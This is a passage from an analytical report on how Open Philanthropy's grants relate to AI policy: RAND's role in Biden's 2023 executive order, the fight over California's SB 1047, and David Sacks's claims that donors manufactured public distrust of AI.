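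This White House would probably have listened to RAND even without Open Philanthropy's money. But Open Philanthropy's connection to these men began well before its grants to RAND. Between 2019 and 2021, it gave $97 million to the Georgetown centre, which Matheny founded.

### The reporting duty

The provision closest to RAND's proposals required companies to tell the government about their largest models. In Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden told the Commerce Department to impose this duty under the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure what the country needs for its defence. It applied to anyone developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", defined as a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts to make biological weapons. Developers had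 to report three kinds of information:

- their training plans and how they protected the training from attack
- who held the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities.

Until officials settled on better criteria, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the developer trained it mainly on biological sequence data. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the 10²⁶ threshold for models in 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days.

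Matheny had proposed much the same reporting requirement four months earlier in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), his testimony to the House Science Committee. He wanted companies to report large clusters, training runs and trained models, and suggested 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for training runs. Alstott's September testimony cited Matheny's and used the same figure.

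The identical number, used for the same purpose, is good evidence that the order's drafters used RAND's work, or that both used a common source. It is not conclusive, because an official in 2023 who wanted a round number that exempted every existing system could have chosen 10²⁶ independently. Alstott described it as several times more than anyone had used to train a model so far.

The order, however, exempted much larger clusters than Matheny or Alstott had in mind. Matheny had suggested a threshold of 1,000 advanced chips and Alstott 10,000. The order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second corresponds to about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of the time, each of which performed roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training. The lower threshold for biological models is also absent from both men's testimony, although it may have been in the drafts RAND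 sent privately.

### Cruz's claim about the six proposals

Cruz went further than Politico and wrote that the order "captures all six" of the policy recommendations in Alstott's testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). The texts of the order and the testimony do not support this claim.

| Alstott's proposal | Section 4 of the order |
|---|---|
| Owners of large clusters report them, secure them and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | Owners report clusters. Commerce proposes rules for reporting foreign customers who train large models. No security standard |
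| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations protect them from theft | Developers report what protection they have. No minimum standard |
| Independent assessors check frontier models, and unsafe models can be held back | Developers report red-team results. No power to stop a release |
| Companies and government can share safety problems under a legal "safe harbor" | No equivalent |
| Sellers of made-to-order DNA, and of machines that make it, check who their customers are | A framework encourages customer checks. Only buyers with federal life-science funding must use sellers that follow it |
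| Sellers screen DNA above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The same framework encourages screening. No set length |

Section 4 of the order covers five of Alstott's six subjects, but mostly in a weaker form. Where he wanted companies to meet a standard, Biden usually asked them to report what they were doing or encouraged them to do more. The reporting of computing clusters is the only part of Alstott's proposals that the order adopted almost in full.

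The order's most important omission is the power to hold back a model, because RAND's researchers had put real effort into proposing it. On 19 April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar, and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff of both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Bordelon had described the email in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, where Hiday said Alstott wanted the proposal kept private because it was not final. If RAND had controlled the drafting, the order should have included licensing. But the reason it didn't may only be that a president cannot easily create a licensing system without Congress, which RAND's drafters would have known.

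Others had also backed several of the ideas. The rules on foreign cloud customers extended an order that Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. For DNA screening, Biden told his science office to draw on existing government guidance. In July 2023 the White House had announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to test their models before release and protect the weights. Sam Altman and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had called for licensing, which would have given the government much more power than a reporting requirement.

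RAND therefore probably had a large influence on the reporting duty, and may well have supplied the 10²⁶ threshold. It had much less influence on the order as a whole, which also dealt with jobs, privacy, consumer protection, immigration and civil rights. The order also addressed the present harms that Raji had feared Congress would overlook, since equity and civil rights were among the eight principles that Biden told agencies to follow.

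### How much Open Philanthropy gave

Open Philanthropy made three large gifts to RAND in 2023. All were to be spent at Matheny's discretion.

In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million, which Matheny put into a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023). In May it made a grant for biosecurity. Politico reported the amount as $10 million, Open Philanthropy later listed $14 million, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Biosecurity Policy* (2023) lists $16.5 million, probably because the funder added money under the original date. In October, the month of the executive order, Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). This grant also funded training and research, along with RAND's graduate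 school and a new centre for China studies.

Politico's total of more than $15 million counts the April and biosecurity gifts, while Cruz's $16 million counts the April and October gifts. The three gifts originally totaled $26 million, and the tax filings collected in Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* show another of $666,667.

Only the April and May grants, worth $15.5 million when Politico first reported them, definitely came before the executive order. The October grant's record lists only the month, so it may have come before or after the order, but money that arrived that late can hardly have paid for much of the drafting.

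Open Philanthropy kept funding RAND after the controversy. Its October 2023 grant page links to three more grants from 2024, totalling $13.5 million, and another $2.5 million followed in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025). In the filings for 2020 to 2024, Good Ventures accounts for $39.3 million of the $50 million in grants to RAND. The filings leave out government contracts, RAND's main source of income, so RAND depended on Good Ventures far less than these figures suggest. But contracts mostly pay for studies that a client has asked for. Money that RAND's president can spend as he likes probably helped the funder's favoured subjects more than its share of the budget would suggest.

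The timing makes it unlikely that the money changed what RAND recommended. Matheny testified to the Senate about the dangers of AI in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023) on 8 March, a month before the first of these gifts. Alstott had a detailed licensing proposal by the middle of April, when any money from that month's gift had barely arrived. Good Ventures wrote in its record of the April gift that the funder had been impressed by Matheny's earlier work on technology and security. The funder was backing someone whose views it knew, and none of the grant pages mentions an executive order or includes a request for a particular policy. The money could still have affected the order by letting Matheny and Alstott hire more people to work on AI.

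Cruz wrongly described Open Philanthropy as "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, but neither company ran or financed the philanthropy.

### RAND's defence of its independence

Hiday told Politico in October 2023 that RAND has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes", and that that year's gifts had not affected its recommendations about AI. According to a note in both Matheny's and Alstott's testimony, RAND screens projects for conflicts of interest, trains its staff to avoid them, requires staff to disclose them, and names the funders of its published research.

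These rules are sensible, but they fit a published study better than the work at issue here. According to the same note, testimony is "not a research publication", and neither is a draft sent privately to the White House. Alstott's testimony does not mention Open Philanthropy, so a senator would not have learned from it that a funder with strong views on AI had given RAND $5.5 million that spring for work on emerging technology. The audience took Alstott seriously, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from him and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

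Matheny had a second potential conflict. In September 2023 he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic was among the few companies likely to face the new reporting duty. Hiday said RAND had reviewed the appointment and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". Even so, he led an organisation that helped write federal rules for a company he helped oversee. Matheny also sat on the board of the Horizon Institute, according to Cruz, and RAND hosted some of the institute's fellows. Cruz asked RAND to name everyone who had worked on the order and anyone at RAND paid by another organisation since January 2021.

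RAND's later research offers some evidence of independence. Alstott had told the Senate that existing AI models could already help people carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. In January 2024 RAND published the final results of an experiment in which teams planned such attacks, some with a chatbot and the internet and some with the internet alone. The chatbot made no statistically significant difference to how viable the plans were. RAND published this result even though Open Philanthropy might have found it inconvenient, and Open Philanthropy continued to fund RAND.

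### The House Science Committee's letter to NIST

By then, the interim report on that experiment had helped provoke a complaint from Congress. Biden's order gave much of the technical work on AI safety to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurements and standards. NIST had 270 days to produce guidelines for red-team testing, among other things, and was setting up an AI Safety Institute. Since few people in government knew how to test advanced models, NIST was likely to pay outside researchers for help, and Politico reported that RAND was one of the candidates.

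On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) lists the signatories as the Republicans Frank Lucas, who chaired the committee, Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte, and the Democrats Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Foushee. Lucas and Lofgren had led the June hearing where Matheny proposed the reporting duty and asked Congress to make sure NIST had enough resources for its AI work.

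The lawmakers supported the institute's purpose but wanted to know how it would choose and oversee the organisations it funded. Nextgov/FCW's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) described their concern that federal money might go to outside groups whose research was not open to inspection. They also criticised AI safety research in general, writing that organisations in the field made speculative claims without evidence and cited work that had not been peer reviewed. They expected NIST to hold anyone it funded to the same scientific standards as other recipients of federal research money.

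The letter did not name RAND, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023). But the lawmakers linked to RAND's interim report on AI and biological attacks as an example of poor research. Their complaints, about scientific quality and open competition, would have applied whoever RAND's donors were. No account of the letter quotes a reference to Open Philanthropy, and it was the press that made the connection. In *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, Politico quoted an anonymous AI policy professional who said people were asking how RAND could take Open Philanthropy's money and then also get government money for this work.

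NIST's public answers were brief. A spokesperson told Politico that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" to support research with outside partners. Another spokesperson, Jennifer Huergo, confirmed that NIST had received the letter and would respond "through the appropriate channels", according to a news story republished by AIPressRoom. On 19 December NIST asked companies and experts for advice on how to evaluate and red-team AI models. The order's deadline was reason enough for the request, though NIST may also have wanted to reassure Congress.

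Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By late February, the institute's staff were preparing for dismissals, Axios reported in *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025). The administration kept the institute but turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose work includes security analyses of leading models, according to Government Executive (2026). In June 2026, Trump signed an order that gives the government early access to some advanced models but prohibits any licensing requirement, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

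## Venture capitalists, accelerationists and California's SB 1047

Unlike Raji and the other academics who criticised Open Philanthropy in 2023, a second group of critics wanted very few rules on AI. These critics, mostly venture capitalists and start-up founders, attacked AI safety's funding as well as its proposals. Their biggest fight with Open Philanthropy's grantees was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill.

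### The accelerationists' case against the funders

Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and oppose most rules on it. Their online movement is called e/acc, short for effective accelerationism, a play on effective altruism. Their most powerful ally is the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 that slowing AI down would cause deaths the technology could have prevented. Someone who believes this will see a safety rule as a cause of deaths, even if its supporters consider it a precaution.

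Andreessen also has money at stake. In a letter to California state senator Scott Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the venture capital firm he co-founded, said it had over $35 billion in committed capital and had invested in nearly 100 companies that develop AI. Some of these companies make or rely on open-source models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can copy and modify them. A rule that made developers responsible for what others did with a published model could hurt these companies badly.

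In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen compared the people calling for AI regulation to supporters of Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers made money from the ban. In his analogy, the bootleggers were AI executives who wanted rules that would keep competitors out. He added that anyone who received a salary or grants to spread panic about AI was probably a bootlegger too. He has also charged that AI safety became astroturfing for large incumbent companies, meaning paid advocacy presented as a spontaneous public movement.

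If Andreessen is right, legislators can discount warnings about AI without examining each one, which makes his charge useful in politics. A bill's author can respond to an objection to a clause by amending it, but no amendment can change who paid the bill's supporters. Open Philanthropy's grants confirm that many advocates of AI safety worked for organisations with a billionaire's money, but not that large AI companies were behind the advocacy.

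### The "culture clash" and the first registered lobbyists

Politico's coverage had also shifted from particular grants to the people who received them. On 30 December 2023 it published Bordelon's *When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington*, about a culture clash between the capital and the effective altruists who had come to work on AI there. VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* quoted Bordelon's description of "a small army of adherents" and an anonymous biosecurity researcher who called funders with links to the movement "an epic infiltration".

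"Infiltration" implies that people hid their loyalties, which is hard to check when the accuser is anonymous and names nobody. More concretely, three people whom VentureBeat's reporter had interviewed about the security of AI models, including Sella Nevo of RAND, all turned out to have close ties to effective altruism. In a small field with one dominant funder, a journalist or legislator who looks for several independent experts may find members of the same network.

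In early 2024, Politico reported that two nonprofits with money from technology billionaires, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, were lobbying Washington directly. Schonauer (2024), in *Trending*, summarised the article and critics' view that the lobbying was a smokescreen to head off regulation and competition. According to the lobbying tracker Legis1, the Center for AI Policy spent $483,720 on lobbying between late 2023 and early 2025, all of it on its own staff.

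That is very little by Washington's standards. Organisations hired 2,136 people to lobby on AI in 2023, according to Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*. A Substack reply to Politico, *Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, estimated that groups sceptical of the rush to advanced AI were outspent by at least 200 to one. But lobbying budgets leave out most of Open Philanthropy's influence, because its money mainly paid for research, training and fellowships. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* put Open Philanthropy's total spending on preventing harm from future AI models at more than $330 million, and listed the Center for AI Safety among its grantees.

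The Center for AI Policy had a harder time raising money. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that "traditional donors" would not fund it and that it would have to close within 30 days without new money. By then it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and was calling for mandatory audits and a government office that could block unsafe models. Its demands and its lack of money both seem hard to reconcile with the idea that billionaires wanted a smokescreen against regulation. Green-Lowe also complained of the press's "unhealthy interest" in the movement's funding, which he said had faded as his staff got to know reporters.

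### What SB 1047 required

Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May, and both chambers approved an amended version at the end of August. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Biden's executive order used the same computing threshold, but the cost test was new. The bill also covered anyone who adapted such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ further operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

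The bill addressed "critical harms", which were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; damage on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it; and other harms of similar gravity. It excluded harm where the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

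SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms. The developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the protocol, follow it, and hold the model back if it posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general, who could have sued them, and could not have punished employees who warned the authorities. The bill also set out plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, and would have created a Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the thresholds.

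This went much further than the reporting duty in Biden's order. But SB 1047 did not require developers to get the state's permission before training or releasing a model, and a California State Assembly committee wrote in its analysis that the bill created no licensing regime. Raji's objection to licensing therefore applies to the bill only in part, because a challenger would have had to pay for audits and lawyers but would not have had to wait for a licence.

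### The sponsors and Open Philanthropy's money

In California, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside organisations that propose or campaign for it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation that works on AI.

The Action Fund was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit run by Dan Hendrycks. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a grant of $5,160,000 and links to three others, of $1,433,000, $4,025,729 and $1,866,559. The four grants total about $12.5 million, and all went to the center itself. One paid for a philosophy fellowship and research prizes. The other three were general support, which can lawfully pay for some lobbying.

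The last of the four grants complicates the critics' account. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* (2023) describes it as an "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations. Open Philanthropy had therefore decided to stop funding the center about four months before Wiener introduced the bill. Its money still helped keep the center running through almost the whole fight over the bill, but a grantee that expects no more grants has less reason to please its funder.

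The other two sponsors had different funding sources. Encode's founder disclosed in 2023 that its main funder was the Omidyar Network, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post based on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, describes Economic Security California Action as a progressive group that wants the benefits of AI shared widely and credits it with the idea for CalCompute.

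### How opponents used the link

The policy writer Dean W. Ball made the fullest attack on the sponsors in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. Ball called Open Philanthropy the "money arm" of effective altruism, said it had given the center nearly $10 million, and wrote that the center had drafted the bill "in all but name". He also noted that Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that campaign for more housing. One of them, California YIMBY, had received $500,000 by the time it sponsored a housing bill of Wiener's that became law in 2021. Ball thought this long relationship helped explain why Wiener agreed with effective altruists about AI.

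Supporters largely accept that the center shaped the bill. The Astral Codex Ten post credits the three sponsors with many of the bill's specifics, and Hendrycks helped write it, according to The American Prospect. This is better evidence of a grantee's influence on legislation than anything Bordelon found about Horizon's fellows. It does not show that Open Philanthropy asked for the bill or chose any of its terms, and Ball did not claim to have evidence that Open Philanthropy had done so.

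The housing argument is weaker. Wiener was already a leading advocate of housing construction, so a housing group's sponsorship of his housing bill is unsurprising. The Astral Codex Ten post traces his interest in AI to gatherings of researchers, entrepreneurs and activists in San Francisco in 2023, and to a personal pitch from one of the author's friends. Effective altruists may well have persuaded him at those events, but that would be ordinary advocacy, and it would explain his interest in AI without any grant to a housing group.

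Ball's best point about the backers concerned Hendrycks, not Open Philanthropy. While working on the bill, Hendrycks co-founded a start-up that might have sold safety services to companies that had to comply with it. After Pirate Wires, which published Ball's article, reported this, Hendrycks said he would divest. The Astral Codex Ten post put the equity he gave up at about $20 million. Lawmakers had good reason to want to know about his stake, even if it didn't affect his views.

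Supporters of the bill, too, pointed to their opponents' ties to the industry. The Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that the bill's shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", would devastate open-source AI, and members of Congress cited her. Supporters replied that Li had founded a billion-dollar start-up with backing from Andreessen Horowitz. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed the bill, and The American Prospect reported that her household held between $16 million and $80 million in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia shares and options. Representative Zoe Lofgren organised a letter against the bill from eight California Democrats in Congress, and the magazine reported that her daughter worked on Google's legal team.

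Conflicts like these are a reason to check someone's claims, but they don't show whether the claims are true. Li's claim can be checked against the bill's final text, which required a developer to be able to shut down only the models and copies it controlled, so a copy on a stranger's computer would not have counted.

### The objections to the text

Andreessen Horowitz's letter to Wiener, dated 2 August 2024, opens with seven objections, all about the bill itself. The firm argued that SB 1047 would reach start-ups, expose them to criminal penalties and new civil liability, drive companies out of California and favour closed models over open ones. It also called the bill vague and the shutdown rule too burdensome. Later in the letter, it argued that the bill violated the US Constitution by burdening trade between states and that existing law already banned most of the harms.

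Some of these objections were fair when the firm made them, but the legislature later addressed them. The firm complained that the bill would cover anyone who adapted a covered model, however little they spent, and the final text includes the $10 million minimum. The firm also worried that competitors could get hold of secrets through public records requests, and the final text exempts safety protocols and audit reports from disclosure. Lawmakers also dropped the criminal penalty for false statements about a model's safety.

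The campaign's most misleading claim was about that penalty. The start-up incubator Y Combinator organised a letter from more than 130 founders warning that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The provision was about perjury, which in California requires wilfully making a false statement. Andreessen Horowitz conceded this in its own letter, and argued more carefully that executives would have to swear to uncertain predictions and might be prosecuted if they left out a risk. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely called the firm's public campaign deceptive but said Ball had criticised the bill in good faith.

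The firm also predicted that the thresholds would soon catch many start-ups because computing was getting cheaper. But the $100 million minimum would have had the opposite effect. If the price halved, a $120 million training run would cost $60 million, and the bill would no longer cover it. The firm was right that some start-ups raise more than $100 million, but the bill counted the computing cost of training one model, not the money a company had raised.

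The objection about open-source models was the hardest to answer, and it did not depend on who funded the bill's sponsors. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care that their model, and most modified copies of it, did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that publishes its model's weights, unlike one that keeps them secret, cannot monitor how people use the model or cut them off, and users can remove the safeguards. Very few open models would have been expensive enough to fall under the bill in 2024, but the start-ups in Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio might have lost access to the best ones.

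### The campaign against the bill

Nobody has a reliable total for what companies and investors spent against SB 1047, because California's lobbying reports do not break spending down by bill. Evidence of their effort comes instead from their hiring and publications. The American Prospect reported that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Governor Gavin Newsom, and that Y Combinator hired its first California lobbyist, who also had close ties to Newsom. OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring, according to KQED's *How California lawmakers AI bills could set a new code of conduct*. Andreessen Horowitz also launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives.

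The American Prospect added up career donations to Lofgren and two other signatories of the congressional letter, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna. It found $4.2 million from AI companies, AI investors and software firms whose trade groups opposed the bill, counting only the members' 20 largest contributors. Nearly $1 million of that came from Google and its employees. Because these are career totals, they don't measure spending against SB 1047. They also don't prove that the donors changed anyone's vote, and Open Philanthropy's grants likewise don't prove that it wrote the bill.

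Both sides commissioned polls. The California Chamber of Commerce found 46 percent against the bill and 28 percent in favour, after telling people that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's poll had found 77 percent support. A poll with wording agreed by people from both camps found Californians 62 to 25 percent in favour, according to the Astral Codex Ten post. That result weakens the astroturfing charge because it suggests the sponsors did not need to invent public support, though most people had probably not thought much about the bill.

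### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

Opponents often described SB 1047 as regulatory capture by the leading AI companies. If that were right, those companies should have supported the bill, but most did not. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had presented themselves as defenders of "the little guy" even though both owned stakes in OpenAI.

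| Company | Position on SB 1047 | Its argument or condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Rules for frontier models should come from the federal government |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | California would become one of the world's "least favorable" places for AI |
| Meta | Opposed | Developers would be less willing to release open-source models |
| Anthropic | Support if amended, then cautiously favourable | Drop the proposed Frontier Model Division, among other changes |
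| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed the bill | Musk had long warned about the risks of AI |

The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes letters to lawmakers in which Google and Meta set out their objections. OpenAI's opposition is the most informative, because the licensing system Altman had urged in 2023 would have been a much higher barrier to newcomers than SB 1047. If OpenAI had wanted regulation to protect its lead, it could have supported this milder bill in its home state. Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, also opposed the bill.

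Anthropic is a harder case because of its ties to Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz and its well-documented influence on the bill. It asked lawmakers to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator. The final version had a board instead. After the amendments, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", which The American Prospect described as just short of an endorsement. But Anthropic's requests weakened the bill, which would also have benefited the start-ups that opposed it. A company trying to shut out competitors would more likely have asked for a stronger regulator and a lower threshold.

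The companies' positions do not rule out every kind of capture. By Raji's reasoning, a rule can protect large companies even if they dislike it. Anthropic already had a written safety policy, so a law that made rivals adopt one would have burdened it less than them. The Astral Codex Ten post went too far when it said that opposition from OpenAI, Meta and Google had proved the critics "exactly wrong". Their opposition is strong evidence against Andreessen's charge that the big companies were behind the bill. It does not settle how the bill would have affected competition, though the $100 million minimum suggests that the bill would have mattered only to a few well-funded challengers.

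### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how a model was used, so that a large system would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not mention Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or anyone's funding.

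The bill's supporters found this hard to believe. Opponents had complained for months that the bill might reach small developers, and Newsom rejected it partly because it left small models out. But his second reason resembles an argument in Andreessen Horowitz's letter, that regulation normally begins when a company offers a product to the public, not when it develops one. Rules on use would do more for someone wrongly turned down by a lender's AI system, but they would do little to stop a terrorist from using a general model to make a weapon, the kind of harm the bill addressed.

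Supporters blamed the veto on lobbying by Newsom's friends and donors, especially the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help him survive a recall election in 2021. Nobody has produced evidence of what the two men discussed. Newsom was already sceptical in May, before the campaign against the bill reached its height, when he told an AI symposium that California could put itself "in a perilous position" if it regulated too much. The lobbying probably made it easier for him to issue a veto he was already inclined towards. Nothing in the record suggests that the attacks on the sponsors' funding affected his decision.

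Ten weeks later, Martin Casado, an Andreessen Horowitz partner who had been one of the bill's most forceful opponents, said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation, according to *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024).

### The same argument over later state laws

In 2025 Wiener succeeded with SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, joined by the Secure AI Project but not the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Anthropic supported the bill. The argument about funders continued. Fortune's *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025) reported that Encode's general counsel accused OpenAI of using subpoenas to intimidate the group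 and of falsely claiming that Musk funded Encode. When Encode and the Secure AI Project took similar proposals to Republican states, the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* noted that Nick Beckstead, who leads the Secure AI Project, had worked at Open Philanthropy for seven years.

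## David Sacks's claim of a billion-dollar campaign, and how the money is counted

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed that a small group of donors had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. Earlier critics had accused Open Philanthropy of influencing particular offices, an executive order or a state bill, but Sacks's accusation was about public opinion as a whole. He based it on a figure of $1 billion, and other critics have since published much larger figures.

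### Sacks's claim and Open Philanthropy's reply

*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes a post on X in which Sacks argued that Open Philanthropy's money had bought a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. Sacks called the donors and the groups they fund the "Doomer Industrial Complex". As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States, and he attributed the American figure to "propaganda money".

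Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic and has mapped hundreds of groups working on existential risk from AI. She traced much of their money to Moskovitz and three other donors: Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. She said these donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk, and that Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest.

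Work to study or reduce a risk includes much more than publicity. A lab that tests whether a model will deceive the people training it counts toward Weiss-Blatt's total, although hardly anyone outside the field reads its papers. Sacks treated all of this money as spending on persuading the public.

Open Philanthropy, which was about to change its name, told Fortune that technology had greatly improved human welfare and that AI could speed up science and economic growth. It said AI also posed "some unprecedented risks", that leaders of both parties shared this view, and that it supported nonpartisan work to manage them. It thus answered the charge that it is hostile to technology, but not the charge that it pays to change public opinion. Sacks was partly right about its aims on that point. In Open Philanthropy's essay *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen listed "building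 broad public awareness" of AI's progress and risks, along with journalism, among the kinds of work they valued. Most of the essay is about testing models, technical safety research, policy and training, and it gives no amount for public awareness.

Weiss-Blatt also told readers that the groups were a "top down" movement, not a grassroots one. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a popular newsletter on effective altruism, told Roytburg that the field was "more fragmented and less sinister". Weiss-Blatt's map partly supports both views. It shows hundreds of university labs, nonprofits and blogs that use similar language, and many of them depend on the same few donors, but a shared donor is not evidence that they coordinate.

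### Whether the money explains the polls

Sacks's two percentages match those in Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which took them from an Ipsos survey on whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. Comparing two countries at one point in time cannot isolate the effect of donations, because China and the United States also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth. Ipsos cautions that its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the general population. The index also put Canada at 40 percent and the Netherlands at 36 percent. If American donors were the main cause of American distrust, the Dutch should have been more optimistic than Americans, but they were less so.

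Changes over time are a better test. According to the same index, the American share had risen four percentage points since 2022, so by this measure attitudes improved slightly during the years when critics say a growing campaign was making them worse.

The Pew Research Center found a different pattern when it asked Americans whether AI's growing use in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who said they were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in December 2022, 52 percent in August 2023 and 50 percent in June 2025. More than a third of the public was already worried before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and nearly all of the increase came in the eight months after the December survey.

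That jump is the best evidence for Sacks's claim, because two open letters about the dangers of AI appeared during those months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May the Center for AI Safety published a statement that compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Weiss-Blatt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, written for the technology site Techdirt, put Open Philanthropy's share of the center's funds at more than 90 percent. The statement got heavy coverage, and Open Philanthropy's money may well have helped make some people more worried.

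But in the same eight months, millions of people also used a capable chatbot for the first time, and newspapers wrote about students using it to cheat. In her own chronology, Weiss-Blatt puts the turning point in February, before either letter, when the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. She also noted that many signatories of the first letter did not believe in existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other problems.

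The period after August 2023 is harder for Sacks to explain. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, but Pew's figure barely moved. If donations were the main cause of distrust, such a large increase should probably have had some visible effect, although the campaign may have already persuaded everyone it could, or money may take years to affect opinion.

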